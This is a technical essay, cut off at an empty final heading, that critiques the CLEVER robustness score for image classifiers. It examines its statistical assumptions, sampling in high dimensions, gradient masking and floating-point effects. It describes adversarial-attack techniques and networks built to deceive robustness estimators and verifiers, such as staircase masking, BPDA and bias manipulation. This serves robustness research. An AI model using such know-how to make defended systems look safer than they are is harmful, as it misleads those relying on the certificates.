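Attacks have improved since 2018. A common evaluation today uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and reports how many inputs a network still classifies correctly at one chosen perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues instead combine attacks that look for the smallest adversarial perturbation of each input. They build the combination step by step, each time giving more computation to the attack that brings the results closest to the best of the whole pool, relative to the number of queries it adds. Each forward or backward pass through the network counts as one query.

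They tested the resulting combinations on 13 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that had not been used in the selection. With 4,000 queries, the ℓ2 combination matched or outperformed AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566 queries, on 12 of the 13 networks. The ℓ1 combination did so on 8 networks with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000, and the ℓ∞ combination reached 10.

If each forward or backward pass counts as one query, CLEVER's published settings require more than a million queries for one image and one target, because they compute 512,000 gradients. Even the 12,000-query combination uses about 85 times fewer. CLEVER takes less computation than exact solvers but more than current attacks.

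Stronger attacks might find smaller perturbations for the same images, which could raise the share of 2018 scores known to be too high above the 25% for Inception-v3. They could not lower that share or confirm the remaining scores.

Scionis and colleagues also found that rankings of defences depend on the perturbation size used to compare them. Changing this size moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places for ℓ2 perturbations. An average CLEVER score has a related weakness, because two networks can have the same average while one has many more images with very small scores.

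Methods for estimating L still trade certainty against speed. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), describes extreme value methods such as CLEVER as scalable and "often" tight in practice, but without formal certificates. According to the review, LipSDP and LipMIP give much stronger guarantees but need much more computation. Jordan and Dimakis measured errors of −37% and +28% even on networks with a few dozen neurons, which is a reason to be cautious about calling the extreme value estimates tight.

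Luo and colleagues also describe a direct search for the largest gradient norm, in which an optimizer changes an input step by step to increase the norm. They used it to check the Lipschitz constants of single activation functions. On a whole network, the same search could test a CLEVER score without any adversarial example. If it finds a point inside the ball with a gradient norm above the fitted location, the estimate of L is too low. The search needs second derivatives, so it suits networks with smooth units such as tanh. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant between kinks, so the second derivatives are zero there and give the optimizer no direction to move in.

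## Do neural networks satisfy the statistical assumptions?

The CLEVER score estimates the local Lipschitz constant L by fitting a reverse Weibull distribution and taking its location parameter. This works only if the rescaled maxima of the gradient norms have a reverse Weibull limit with L as its endpoint, and if a few hundred batch maxima are enough to locate that endpoint. ReLU networks violate the first condition. Smooth networks can satisfy it, but images have so many input dimensions that the endpoint may lie too far above the sampled maxima for the fit to locate it accurately.

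### ReLU networks have finitely many gradients

The argument against a reverse Weibull limit comes from an appendix to the CLEVER paper itself. In Theorem D.1, Weng and colleagues describe the gradient norms of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is on where w·x + b > 0 and off elsewhere, so a hyperplane separates the two states (a line, if the input has two entries). The gradient of the margin is the sum of fixed contributions from the units that are on. The hyperplanes of all U units divide the input space into regions, and the gradient is constant inside each one. With d input entries there are at most

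M = C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. The gradient norm therefore takes at most M different values.

Weng and colleagues illustrate this with two input entries and three units. Three lines divide the plane into 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, and the probability of drawing a given gradient norm is the share of the ball's area where the gradient has that norm. For a concrete case, take the margin

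g(x) = 5 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The ℓ2 norm of the network's gradient is 0, 1, 1.41, 2.24 or 2.83, depending on the region, and it is largest where all three units are on. A ball of radius 0.3 around (0.25, 0.25) does not reach that region, so L is 1.41 in that ball. In a ball of radius 1, the region covers 27% of the area and L is 2.83. A batch of 1,024 points from the larger ball is practically certain to include a point in the region, so every batch has the same maximum and there is nothing to extrapolate.

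The same reasoning applies to every network that the theorem covers. A region that extends into the interior of the ball has positive volume there, so the largest gradient norm occurs with positive probability. The sample maximum therefore has no non-degenerate limit, reverse Weibull or otherwise. This is easy to miss because the theorem describes the distribution function of the gradient norm as piecewise linear, while the proof shows that it is piecewise constant. If the function were continuous and piecewise linear, the sample maximum would have a reverse Weibull limit with shape 1.

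Deeper ReLU networks also have finitely many patterns of active units and a constant gradient within each pattern, so the conclusion also holds for them. It does not apply to the two one-hidden-layer networks in the paper's experiments, which use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

### Does a very large number of regions help?

A defender of the method can reply that a network with 1,000 input entries and 1,000 hidden units can have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰¹. A sample of 512,000 points would rarely contain the same gradient norm twice, so the norms would look like draws from a continuous distribution. Statisticians often treat discrete quantities with closely spaced values as continuous, and the approximation is usually harmless.

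The reply does not prove two necessary claims, that the continuous distribution resembling the sample has an upper tail of the right form and that its endpoint is L. A small change to the units of a constructed network can make the sample look as continuous as one likes without making the endpoint equal to L.

Let the network have 1,000 input entries, each feeding one hidden unit, and let the margin be

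g(x) = 11 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − … − ReLU(x₁₀₀₀).

Every entry of the input x₀ is 0.001, so all the units are on and the margin is 10. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the dual norm of the gradient is the number of units that are on, so L = 1,000. The Lipschitz bound is 10/1,000 = 0.01, and it is exact because adding 0.01 to every entry reduces the margin to zero.

Now sample uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 5. Each entry is positive with a probability of almost exactly one half, independently of the others. The gradient norm therefore averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 16. All the units are on with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The maxima of batches of 1,024 points have a mean of about 551 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, which gives these estimates:

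| Estimate of L | Value | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of 512,000 sampled norms | about 575 | 0.017 |
| Reverse Weibull matching the maxima, shape 10 | about 597 | 0.017 |
| Reverse Weibull matching the maxima, shape 20 | about 641 | 0.016 |
| True value | 1,000 | 0.010 |

The endpoint would be 1,000 only if the shape parameter were above 100. The network has adversarial examples at every distance from just above 0.010, so all three estimated bounds are wrong. If the units' contributions differed slightly in size, almost every region would have a different gradient norm and the sample would look continuous, but the estimates would barely change.

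Trained networks are built differently from this example, and their units do not switch independently, so the example shows only that having many regions does not by itself justify the continuous approximation. Anyone who relies on that approximation needs evidence that the network's steepest regions are not much steeper than the steepest ones sampled.

### The goodness-of-fit test

Weng and colleagues offer empirical evidence instead of a proof. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the batch maxima for each image follow the fitted distribution. For each value, the test compares the share of observed maxima at or below it with the probability that the fitted distribution assigns to the same range. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the maxima do follow the fitted distribution.

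Weng and colleagues count a fit as good if its p-value exceeds 0.05. They report the share of good fits for 66 combinations of eleven networks, three kinds of target class and two norms. The share is 100% in 40 of these combinations. It is below 98% only for the bounded-ReLU network on MNIST, where it falls as low as 93.3%. They conclude that these results empirically validate the reverse Weibull distribution.

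These pass rates can't be taken at face value, because they are higher than even a correct distribution should produce. At the 5% level, the test rejects a correct distribution 5% of the time if its parameters were fixed before anyone saw the data, so about 95% of the images should pass. The chance that 100 independent images would all pass is 0.6%, yet all 100 images passed for Inception-v3 with every target and norm.

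The explanation is that the parameters were not fixed in advance. Fitting the location, scale and shape to the maxima pulls the fitted curve towards the observed one, which shrinks D. The usual p-values do not allow for this. Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, measured the effect on 2,000 simulated samples of 100 values each. The assumed family of distributions was correct every time:

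| Distribution tested | Rejected with the usual threshold | Rejected with a refitted bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, parameters known | 5.1% | – |
| Normal, mean and variance fitted | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Exponential, rate fitted | 0.7% | 5.2% |

Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008), in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*, give an example in which the error persists as the sample grows. They trace it to simulations that do not re-estimate the parameters on each simulated sample.

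Weng and Zhang's published code makes the test even easier to pass, because it uses the test's p-value to choose among its seven fits.

The bounded-ReLU network's 93.3% pass rate looks worrying, because about 33 of its 500 images failed a test that a correct model with fitted parameters should almost never fail. Its average score also exceeded the attack distance for all three targets. But a high pass rate does not rule out that error, since up to a quarter of the ℓ2 scores on Inception-v3 were too high even though every image passed.

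A user can repair the calibration with the refitted bootstrap in the last column of the table:

1. Fit the reverse Weibull distribution to the observed maxima and record D.
2. Draw the same number of values from the fitted distribution, fit a new distribution to them by the same procedure and record its D.
3. Repeat the second step several hundred times.
4. Take the share of simulated gaps that are at least as large as the observed one as the p-value.

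### A good fit says little about the endpoint

Even a correctly calibrated test mostly compares the distributions where the data are, while the CLEVER score depends on the distribution's endpoint, which lies beyond the data. In the earlier example, reverse Weibull distributions with shapes 10 and 20 had the same mean and standard deviation but endpoints of 1.00 and 1.45. The second endpoint gives a robustness bound about 31% lower than the first.

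The two distribution functions never differ by more than about 0.013. With 500 maxima, the usual 5% threshold for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D is 1.358/√500, or 0.061, which is nearly five times as large. The threshold would fall to 0.013 only with about 11,000 maxima. Refitting the curve lowers the threshold, but the refitted curve also follows the data more closely, so the two distributions remain hard to tell apart.

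The fitting procedure also cannot reveal that the data have no clear endpoint, because every reverse Weibull distribution has one. Fitted shape and location parameters that grow towards infinity would suggest the problem, but the program's penalty on the shape suppresses this growth.

Fitting the generalized extreme value distribution instead of the reverse Weibull can reveal when the sample does not support a finite endpoint, because its shape parameter γ can be negative, zero or positive. If the confidence interval for γ includes zero, the maxima do not establish a finite endpoint, and the location estimated by a reverse Weibull fit depends more on the choice of family than on the sample.

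### Random points in 3,072 dimensions

The test also cannot detect steep regions that contain no sampled points. In high dimensions, such regions can span most of the ball's radius, because nearly all uniformly sampled points lie close to the surface. A point falls within the inner 99% of the radius with probability 0.99^d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, this is about 4 in 10¹⁴.

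In an ℓ∞ ball of radius R = 5, a uniformly sampled point lies within 99% of the radius only if none of its 3,072 coordinates differs from the center by more than 4.95. Each coordinate meets this condition with probability 0.99, so all of them meet it with probability 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The published settings use 512,000 points for each CIFAR-10 image and target. A user would have to score about 50 million images to expect one point in the inner 99% of the radius. On MNIST, about 190 of the 512,000 points would lie there. On ImageNet, the probability that a given point lies there is about 10⁻⁶⁵⁷.

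The inner part of the ball matters most for the score. The average ℓ2 scores on CIFAR-10 were at most 0.62, so the perturbations estimated to be safe lie within about an eighth of the ball's radius of 5. At a distance of 5, a random perturbation changes a typical pixel value by about 0.09, or 23 of the 256 brightness levels, so the sampled gradients come from visibly noisy images. If the margin is steeper near the clean image than among the noisy ones, the estimate of L is too low. In the opposite case, the score may be lower than necessary but can still be a valid bound.

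The published sampling program spreads the distances more evenly, so it samples points close to the input, but it still chooses their directions at random. In 3,072 dimensions, only about one random direction in 300 million is within 84 degrees of any given direction. A sample of 512,000 points would therefore almost certainly miss a steep region that lies entirely within 84 degrees of an attack's direction.

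Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022), in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, studied the same difficulty in random search for a function's minimum. They call a problem with d variables high-dimensional when the number of points is much smaller than 2^d, which for up to a million points means more than about 20 variables. CLEVER uses 512,000 points, or about 2¹⁹, on images with at least 784 variables. They found that in such problems the classical convergence rates are far too optimistic, because these rates describe a limit that no practical sample approaches.

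Spreading the points more evenly does not help much. Noonan and Zhigljavsky found that evenly spaced sequences improve on random points only in small dimensions. They also found that sampling from a well-chosen part of the space was much more efficient than sampling from all of it, which supports using a smaller ball.

Extrapolation does not avoid the curse of dimensionality. *Performance of global random search algorithms for large dimensions*, by Pepelyshev, Zhigljavsky and Žilinskas, shows that statistical estimates of the minimum also suffer from it. These estimates play the same role as CLEVER's estimate of the maximum.

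### The shape at a smooth peak

Smooth networks avoid the problem of finitely many gradients, and de Haan's ellipsoid argument for a function's minimum gives their shape parameter. Suppose the gradient norm has a single highest point x* inside an ℓ2 ball of radius R. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes at a peak, so near x* the gradient norm is approximately

L − ½(x − x*)ᵀA(x − x*),

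where A is a matrix with positive eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d. The points where the gradient norm is within e of L form an ellipsoid with semi-axes √(2e/λ₁) to √(2e/λ_d). Dividing its volume by the volume of the ball gives

P(Y > L − e) ≈ (2e)^(d/2) / (R^d √(λ₁λ₂…λ_d)).

Replacing e with te multiplies this probability by t^(d/2). This scaling is the condition for a reverse Weibull limit with shape c = d/2, so a smooth network of this kind satisfies CLEVER's assumption about the limit.

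The difficulty is the size of the shape. Let the peak be at the centre of the ball, with the same curvature λ in every direction. The gradient norm then drops by D = λR²/2 between the peak and the surface, and the probability above becomes (e/D)^(d/2). The shortfall formula for sample maxima applies with D in place of L:

| Dataset | Shape d/2 | Mean shortfall, 1,024 points | Mean shortfall, 512,000 points |
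|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 392 | 98% of D | 97% of D |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 99.5% of D | 99.1% of D |
| ImageNet | 75,264 | 99.99% of D | 99.98% of D |

Halving the shortfall on MNIST from its starting value of D would take about 2³⁹², or 10¹¹⁸, points, so extrapolation has to cover nearly the whole drop. For shape 392, the endpoint lies about 306 standard deviations above the mean of the batch maxima, and a generalized extreme value fit would have to distinguish γ = −0.0026 from zero.

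How much this matters depends on D. If the gradient norm varies by 2% across the ball, missing almost the entire drop causes an error of about 2%. If the gradient norm at the peak is twice that at the surface, the sampled maximum is about half of L, so the bound is nearly twice as large as it should be.

The shape parameter can also differ from d/2. If the gradient norm falls in only m directions and stays constant in the others, the ellipsoid argument gives m/2, so a network that responds to only a few features of an image could have a small shape parameter. If the steepest point is on the surface of an ℓ2 ball and the norm falls steadily towards the inside, the shape parameter is (d + 1)/2. If the steepest point is at a corner of an ℓ∞ ball and the norm falls steadily along every edge, it is d.

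Drawing more points from promising areas does not by itself remove the dependence on dimension. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (Kontoyiannis and Meyn, 2026) considers samples from a Gibbs distribution, which favours points where the function being minimized is low. If the strength of this preference is fixed, the best of N samples still approaches the minimum at the rate N^(−2/d), where d is the dimension. Adjusting the strength to the desired accuracy gives a much better rate, but multiplies the computation required by a factor that grows rapidly with d.

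### Maximum likelihood and small shapes

A small shape makes extrapolation easier but can invalidate the standard theory of maximum likelihood, the method CLEVER uses to fit its distribution. Under that theory, the errors of the estimates are approximately normal and shrink in proportion to 1/√m for m observations. Richard Smith showed in 1985 that the theory fails for distributions with an unknown endpoint when the shape is below 2.

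The standard theory applies only if the information about the endpoint a is finite. It measures the information in each observation by the average curvature of the log-likelihood, which includes the average of 1/(a − y)². Near a, the reverse Weibull density is proportional to (a − y)^(c−1), so the average of 1/(a − y)² is finite only if the integral of u^(c−3) converges near zero, where u = a − y. This requires c > 2.

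The consequences depend on the shape:

| Shape | Behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimate of the endpoint |
|---|---|
| c > 2 | standard theory holds |
| 1 < c < 2 | error shrinks faster, like m^(−1/c), but is not normal |
| c < 1 | likelihood has no maximum |

When the shape parameter is between 1 and 2, the estimate can be very accurate because many observations lie close to the endpoint, but the usual standard errors and confidence intervals are wrong. The shape parameter can be below 2 when the gradient norm decreases from its peak in fewer than four directions.

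An image network with a smooth peak in all directions has a shape parameter far above 2, so the standard theory applies if the maxima follow the reverse Weibull distribution. The estimate can still be inaccurate, because the theory only describes how the error shrinks as the number of maxima grows. With a shape parameter in the hundreds, the error can remain very large for any practical number of maxima.

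### Checks for a computed score

Some errors in the estimate of L are easy to find, because a single gradient norm above the fitted location proves that the estimate is too low. The input x₀ is the first point to check. The sampling program, *estimate_gradient_norm.py*, computes and prints the gradient norm there but leaves it out of the batch maxima. In the constructed network with 1,000 units, the norm at x₀ is 1,000, so every estimate in the table is too low. A user can include this norm without extra computation by taking the larger of it and the fitted location.

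Repeating the calculation with several radii tests whether the sample missed a steep area near the input. The true L cannot decrease as the ball grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. If a gradient norm sampled at radius 0.5 exceeds the location fitted at radius 5, the larger ball's estimate is too low. Some radii should be well below the score. In the constructed network, every point within 0.001 of the input has a gradient norm of 1,000, but a ball of radius 0.01 still gives batch maxima of only about 600.

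An attack can provide another check. If it reduces the margin to zero at a distance D from x₀, inside the ball, then L must be at least g(x₀)/D. Gradients along the path to the adversarial example are also worth computing, because random sampling almost never explores that direction.

The most thorough check is gradient ascent on the gradient norm, the direct search that Luo and colleagues describe. Good starting points are x₀ and the sampled points with the largest gradient norms. If a step moves the point outside the ball, the program has to return it to the ball before the next step.

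Kontoyiannis and Meyn analyse a similar method for minimization, in which random exploration chooses a starting point and gradient descent refines it. Once the starting point is in the right area, the additional computation grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Finding the right area is still the hard part, so an ascent that finds nothing steeper does not confirm the estimate, because it may have started in the wrong area.

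This search has no direction to follow on a ReLU network, but a user can replace each ReLU with softplus during the search and then compute the original network's gradient norm at the points found. This would work from any starting point on the constructed network, because raising any input entry increases the gradient norm of the softplus version. The search would therefore move all 1,000 entries upwards until every unit is on.

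## Does gradient masking make the estimate too optimistic?

Gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients uninformative without removing its adversarial examples. It can make a network's CLEVER score far too high. In April 2018, three months after the CLEVER paper appeared, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) described a network that is easy to fool although every sampled gradient is zero. Weng and colleagues replied that users can remove such masking before they compute the score. This prevents the inflated score in Goodfellow's example, but the score then applies to a different network from the one under evaluation.

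### A staircase in front of the network

Goodfellow takes an ordinary undefended network and rounds every input entry before passing it on. The rounding function is

h(x) = ⌈cx⌉/c,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number and c is the number of steps per unit. With c = 255, the steps match the brightness levels of an 8-bit image. An adversarial image stored in that format passes through the staircase unchanged, so it still fools the network.

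The staircase is flat between jumps, so its gradient there is zero. Random points almost surely miss the jumps, so all 512,000 sampled gradient norms are zero, and so is the estimate of L. The ratio of the margin to this estimate is infinite, so the published algorithm returns its maximum score, R = 5.

Goodfellow concedes that CLEVER was not meant for this function. The staircase can jump by 1/255 after an arbitrarily small change in the input, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. He replaces each jump with a steep linear ramp, which gives the function a finite Lipschitz constant and meets the theorem's condition. But if the ramps are narrow enough, the sampled points still fall outside them.

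### How narrow the ramps have to be

Let r be the fraction of each step that the ramp takes up. The ramp rises by 1/c over a width of r/c, so its slope is 1/r. An input entry lies on a flat part with probability 1 − r, and its gradient entry is then zero. Otherwise the ramp multiplies the gradient entry by 1/r. All 784 gradient entries of an MNIST image vanish together with probability of about (1 − r)^784:

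| Ramp fraction r | Chance of an all-zero gradient at one point | Expected points with a nonzero gradient, out of 512,000 | Factor on each surviving entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10⁻⁷⁶ | all | 5 |
| 10⁻³ | 46% | 278,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.92% | 400 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.99992% | 0.4 | 1 billion |

Goodfellow's illustration uses r = 0.2, which makes the gradient zero for a single input entry 80% of the time but almost never for a whole image. On average, 157 of the 784 gradient entries remain nonzero, each five times as large as before. For a linear margin, this raises the ℓ2 norm of the gradient by a factor of about 2.2 (√5), so the score falls to less than half its original value and the network looks less robust.

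Narrower ramps strengthen this effect until they are so narrow that no sampled point lands on one. At r = 10⁻⁶, about 400 points still do. If the margin is linear and all its gradient entries have the same size, one nonzero entry gives a norm about 36,000 times the original. The fitted location has to exceed that norm, so the score falls almost to zero.

The sample contains about 400 million input entries (512,000 × 784), so r must be of order 10⁻⁹ for all of them to miss the ramps. Even at 10⁻⁹, a sample has a 67% chance of containing only zeros. About a third of the images would get a score near zero and the rest would get 5, which a user would probably notice. To hide the ramps on all 500 images of an MNIST test, r would have to be well below 5 × 10⁻¹².

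Single-precision arithmetic cannot represent most such ramps. With r = 10⁻⁹ and 255 steps, a ramp is 4 × 10⁻¹² wide, but neighbouring single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Nearly every ramp therefore falls between two representable numbers, and the function in effect jumps there again. The exception is the step at zero, where the numbers lie much closer together. In double precision, each ramp would contain at least 35,000 numbers, so Goodfellow's continuous example is possible there as well as in theory.

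The Lipschitz theorem still holds in this example. The true L of the network with ramps can be a billion times that of the original network, and dividing the margin by this larger L would give a tiny but valid bound. The error comes entirely from the estimate of L.

### Rounding and saturated units

Goodfellow also argues that every function on a digital computer is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous, because rounding makes its value change in discrete jumps. In the CLEVER repository's README, huanzhang12 calls Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable" and says this argument is incorrect because software can compute gradients by automatic differentiation.

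Goodfellow is right about the network's computed output. Murray (2026) also points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that a network run in floating-point arithmetic has no finite Lipschitz constant, because rounding can put the outputs for two almost identical inputs a whole step apart. But backpropagation does not differentiate this rounded output. It applies the chain rule to the formulas behind the network, so rounding normally changes the gradient slightly instead of setting it to zero. If finite precision alone set gradients to zero, every network would score 5, but the average ℓ2 scores in the 2018 tests ranged from about 0.05 to 3.3.

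Rounding can still invalidate a robustness claim. Murray tested a Lipschitz-based certifier on three ordinary single-precision image classifiers and found counterexamples to its certificates only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. He then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and cancelled it in the output layer. The model kept its accuracy of 98.33%, but its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The certifier approved 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3, but Murray found a differently classified image within that radius for 24 of them.

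Sampled gradients would not reveal this manipulation either, since a bias affects the gradient only by changing which units are on. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled every verifier they tested with networks built to detect the order and precision of the computer's operations. Finite precision is therefore a weakness of proofs as well as of CLEVER, and the most serious known cases involve networks designed to exploit it.

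Automatic differentiation can also fail in contrived cases. In *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) give a sum of ReLU terms with a kink at every number the computer can represent. The sum is a straight line with slope 1, but automatic differentiation returns a wrong slope at every representable input, and the designer can choose that slope freely. Setting it to zero would make CLEVER overestimate the robustness of a smooth function. In single precision, this takes about four billion kinks. For networks in which every neuron has its own bias, Lee and colleagues proved that automatic differentiation is correct wherever the derivative exists. Their theorem covers derivatives with respect to the weights, not the inputs that CLEVER uses, so it supports the reply only indirectly.

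Saturation is a more realistic danger. A sigmoid unit maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and its curve is so flat for inputs far from zero that the computed slope can round to zero. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained a three-layer network with a penalty that pushed its hidden sigmoid units towards 0 or 1. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the loss gradient was exactly zero. A one-step gradient attack lowered accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%. When Brendel and Bethge computed the gradient with less steep sigmoids and applied the resulting perturbations to the original network, accuracy fell to 1.7%.

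Weng and colleagues answer that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. This avoids the problem of a saturated softmax, because multiplying all the scores by 100 can flatten the probabilities but multiplies the margin and its gradient equally, so their ratio stays the same. Using raw scores does not help when hidden units saturate, as they did in Brendel and Bethge's network. Random sampling might help there, because some units may leave their flat range at points far from the image. Weng and colleagues make a similar argument about masking confined to a small area around the input, but they did not test a network with deliberately saturated hidden units.

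### Replacing the staircase by the identity

For a known staircase, Weng and colleagues use a technique that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed for attacks. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the network normally in the forward pass but replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Since h(x) is close to x, the approximation for a staircase can be the identity function, whose slope is 1. The sampling step of CLEVER then becomes:

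1. Draw a random point x from the ball around x₀.
2. Apply the transformation to get h(x).
3. Compute the gradient of the undefended network's margin at h(x), and use its dual norm as the sample.

Weng and colleagues tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with 100 randomly chosen images, skipping those it misclassified. They drew 200 batches of 1,024 points. One transformation reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, leaving 8 of the 256 brightness levels. The other was JPEG compression at quality 75. The table gives average ℓ2 scores and the average distance of the Carlini–Wagner attack:

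| Target class | No transformation | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 | 0.528 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 | 0.661 |

The transformations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, so the repair prevents the jump to 5 that Goodfellow described. Weng and colleagues conclude that the transformations do not make the network more robust. Athalye and colleagues' attack supports this conclusion, since it reduced an ImageNet defence based on input transformations to 0% accuracy.

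The CLEVER experiment itself is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the method leaves out the slope of the transformation and so would not reflect a real improvement either. Suppose a transformation rounds every pixel of a purely black-and-white image to the nearer of 0 and 1. No ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5 can then have any effect, but the repaired score still depends on the undefended network's gradients and could be far below 0.5. Weng and colleagues also report only one attack distance per target, not one for each transformation, so the table cannot show whether the repaired scores are valid for the transformed networks.

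### A score for a different network

An attacker can use an approximate gradient because running the defended network on the resulting image shows whether the attack worked. CLEVER has no such check, so errors in the gradients lead to errors in its estimate of L. The Lipschitz theorem requires the steepest gradient of the network under evaluation. BPDA gives the gradients of a surrogate, the network without its staircase, so the theorem would not apply to the defended network even if the sample included the surrogate's steepest point.

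The surrogate can make the score too high, as an example with one pixel shows. Reducing brightness from 8 bits to 3 maps levels 0–31 to level 0 and levels 32–63 to level 32. Suppose the pixel has level 31 and the undefended margin is 0.1 − u, where u is the pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The transformation sets the pixel to 0, so the margin is 0.1. The surrogate's gradient has size 1, so the repaired score is also 0.1. But raising the pixel by one level, or 0.004, changes the transformed brightness to 0.125 and the margin to −0.025. The score is therefore about 25 times the true minimum perturbation.

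A valid bound has to allow for the rounding. If each step has width s, a perturbation of ℓ∞ size t can change the transformed input by almost t + s. The defended network therefore keeps its prediction whenever t is at most

g(h(x₀))/L − s,

where g is the undefended margin and L its Lipschitz constant in a large enough ball around h(x₀). For 3-bit images, s is 0.125. Even for Goodfellow's 255 steps it is 0.0039, while the average ℓ∞ scores of the three ImageNet networks in the 2018 tests were only 0.001 to 0.003. Subtracting s from scores of that size leaves nothing, so the theorem would guarantee no safe perturbation size at all.

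### Recognizing masked gradients

Goodfellow's remaining objection is that a user who gets a high CLEVER score cannot tell whether the network is robust or its gradients are masked. Anyone who inspects the sampled gradients can easily recognize the pure staircase, because every gradient is zero and the score equals R. But partial masking may leave some ordinary-looking gradients and a plausible score.

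Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers, who know how their network processes its input. They associate Goodfellow's concern with black-box attacks, which estimate gradients by changing the input slightly and observing the output. But his staircase example also applies in the white-box setting, because backpropagation through the staircase gives a gradient of zero. Their code could not handle the staircase until they added BPDA in August 2018.

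A network's designers may not realize that its gradients are masked, even if they know every layer. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, the conference where Weng and colleagues presented CLEVER. The designers of all nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. One attack technique, BPDA, handles gradients that are missing or numerically wrong. Attacking a defence that randomizes the input or the network requires averaging over the randomness, and attacking one whose very deep computation makes gradients vanish or explode requires a change of variables.

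Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fail on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

Checking for any of these requires running attacks, so even a user who chose CLEVER because it doesn't depend on attacks needs them to find out whether the gradients are usable. Passing all five checks still doesn't rule out masking as the main source of a defence's apparent robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which studied defences that inject random noise into the network.

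## What statistical guarantee does the estimate carry?

The published CLEVER score carries no statistical guarantee. A user can add a margin of error, but it is valid only if the batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution. Without that assumption, the samples show only that gradients steeper than any sampled occur in a very small fraction of the ball, which an attacker can still exploit.

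### The theorem, the endpoint and the score

The Lipschitz theorem involves no probability. Its bound is certain to hold for the true L or any larger number.

The fitted location a is random, because a new sample of gradients would give a different value. At best, it approaches L as the number of batches and the number of points per batch both grow, and only if the reverse Weibull assumption holds.

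The score divides the margin by a, so the theorem guarantees that it is a lower bound on the minimum perturbation only if a is at least L. Weng and colleagues use the point estimate a without a confidence interval. Even in the ideal case where a is normally distributed around L, it falls below L half the time. The score is then larger than the Lipschitz bound, though it may still be smaller than the minimum perturbation.

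A confidence statement needs an upper limit U on L. If U is at least L with probability 97.5%, then g(x₀)/U, capped at R, is a valid lower bound with at least the same probability.

### Adding a margin of error

Knuth and colleagues construct such a limit for their robot planner. They choose a probability ρ and compute

U = a + Φ⁻¹(ρ) · ξ,

where ξ is the standard error of the fitted location and Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. They use ρ = 0.975, for which Φ⁻¹(ρ) is 1.96. Their results for the error of the learned model were:

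| System | Fitted location | Margin | Margin as share of location | p-value of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 0.117 | 0.0007 | 0.6% | 0.56 |
| Quadrotor | 0.205 | 0.011 | 5% | 0.43 |
| Robot arm | 0.087 | 0.001 | 1% | 0.58 |
| Robot arm with obstacle | 0.156 | 0.010 | 6% | 0.37 |

The formula requires independent samples from one distribution, a deterministic system, and a fit that passes a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level. The probability ρ also holds only in the limit of infinitely large blocks. The first arm experiment was far from that limit, because its 275 data points for this estimate form at most 137 pairs with no point in common. The planner needs three Lipschitz constants, and if the samples are independent, all three estimates are high enough with probability ρ³, or about 93%.

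In every reported closed-loop trial, the robot stayed within the tracking error the planner had computed. This is encouraging, but it tests the constants only indirectly, because the robots visited a small part of the region that the constants have to cover.

The margin accounts only for random variation in the fit, not for steep regions that the sample missed, blocks that are too small, or a wrong distribution family, which the goodness-of-fit test may fail to detect.

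### How wide the margin would be for CLEVER

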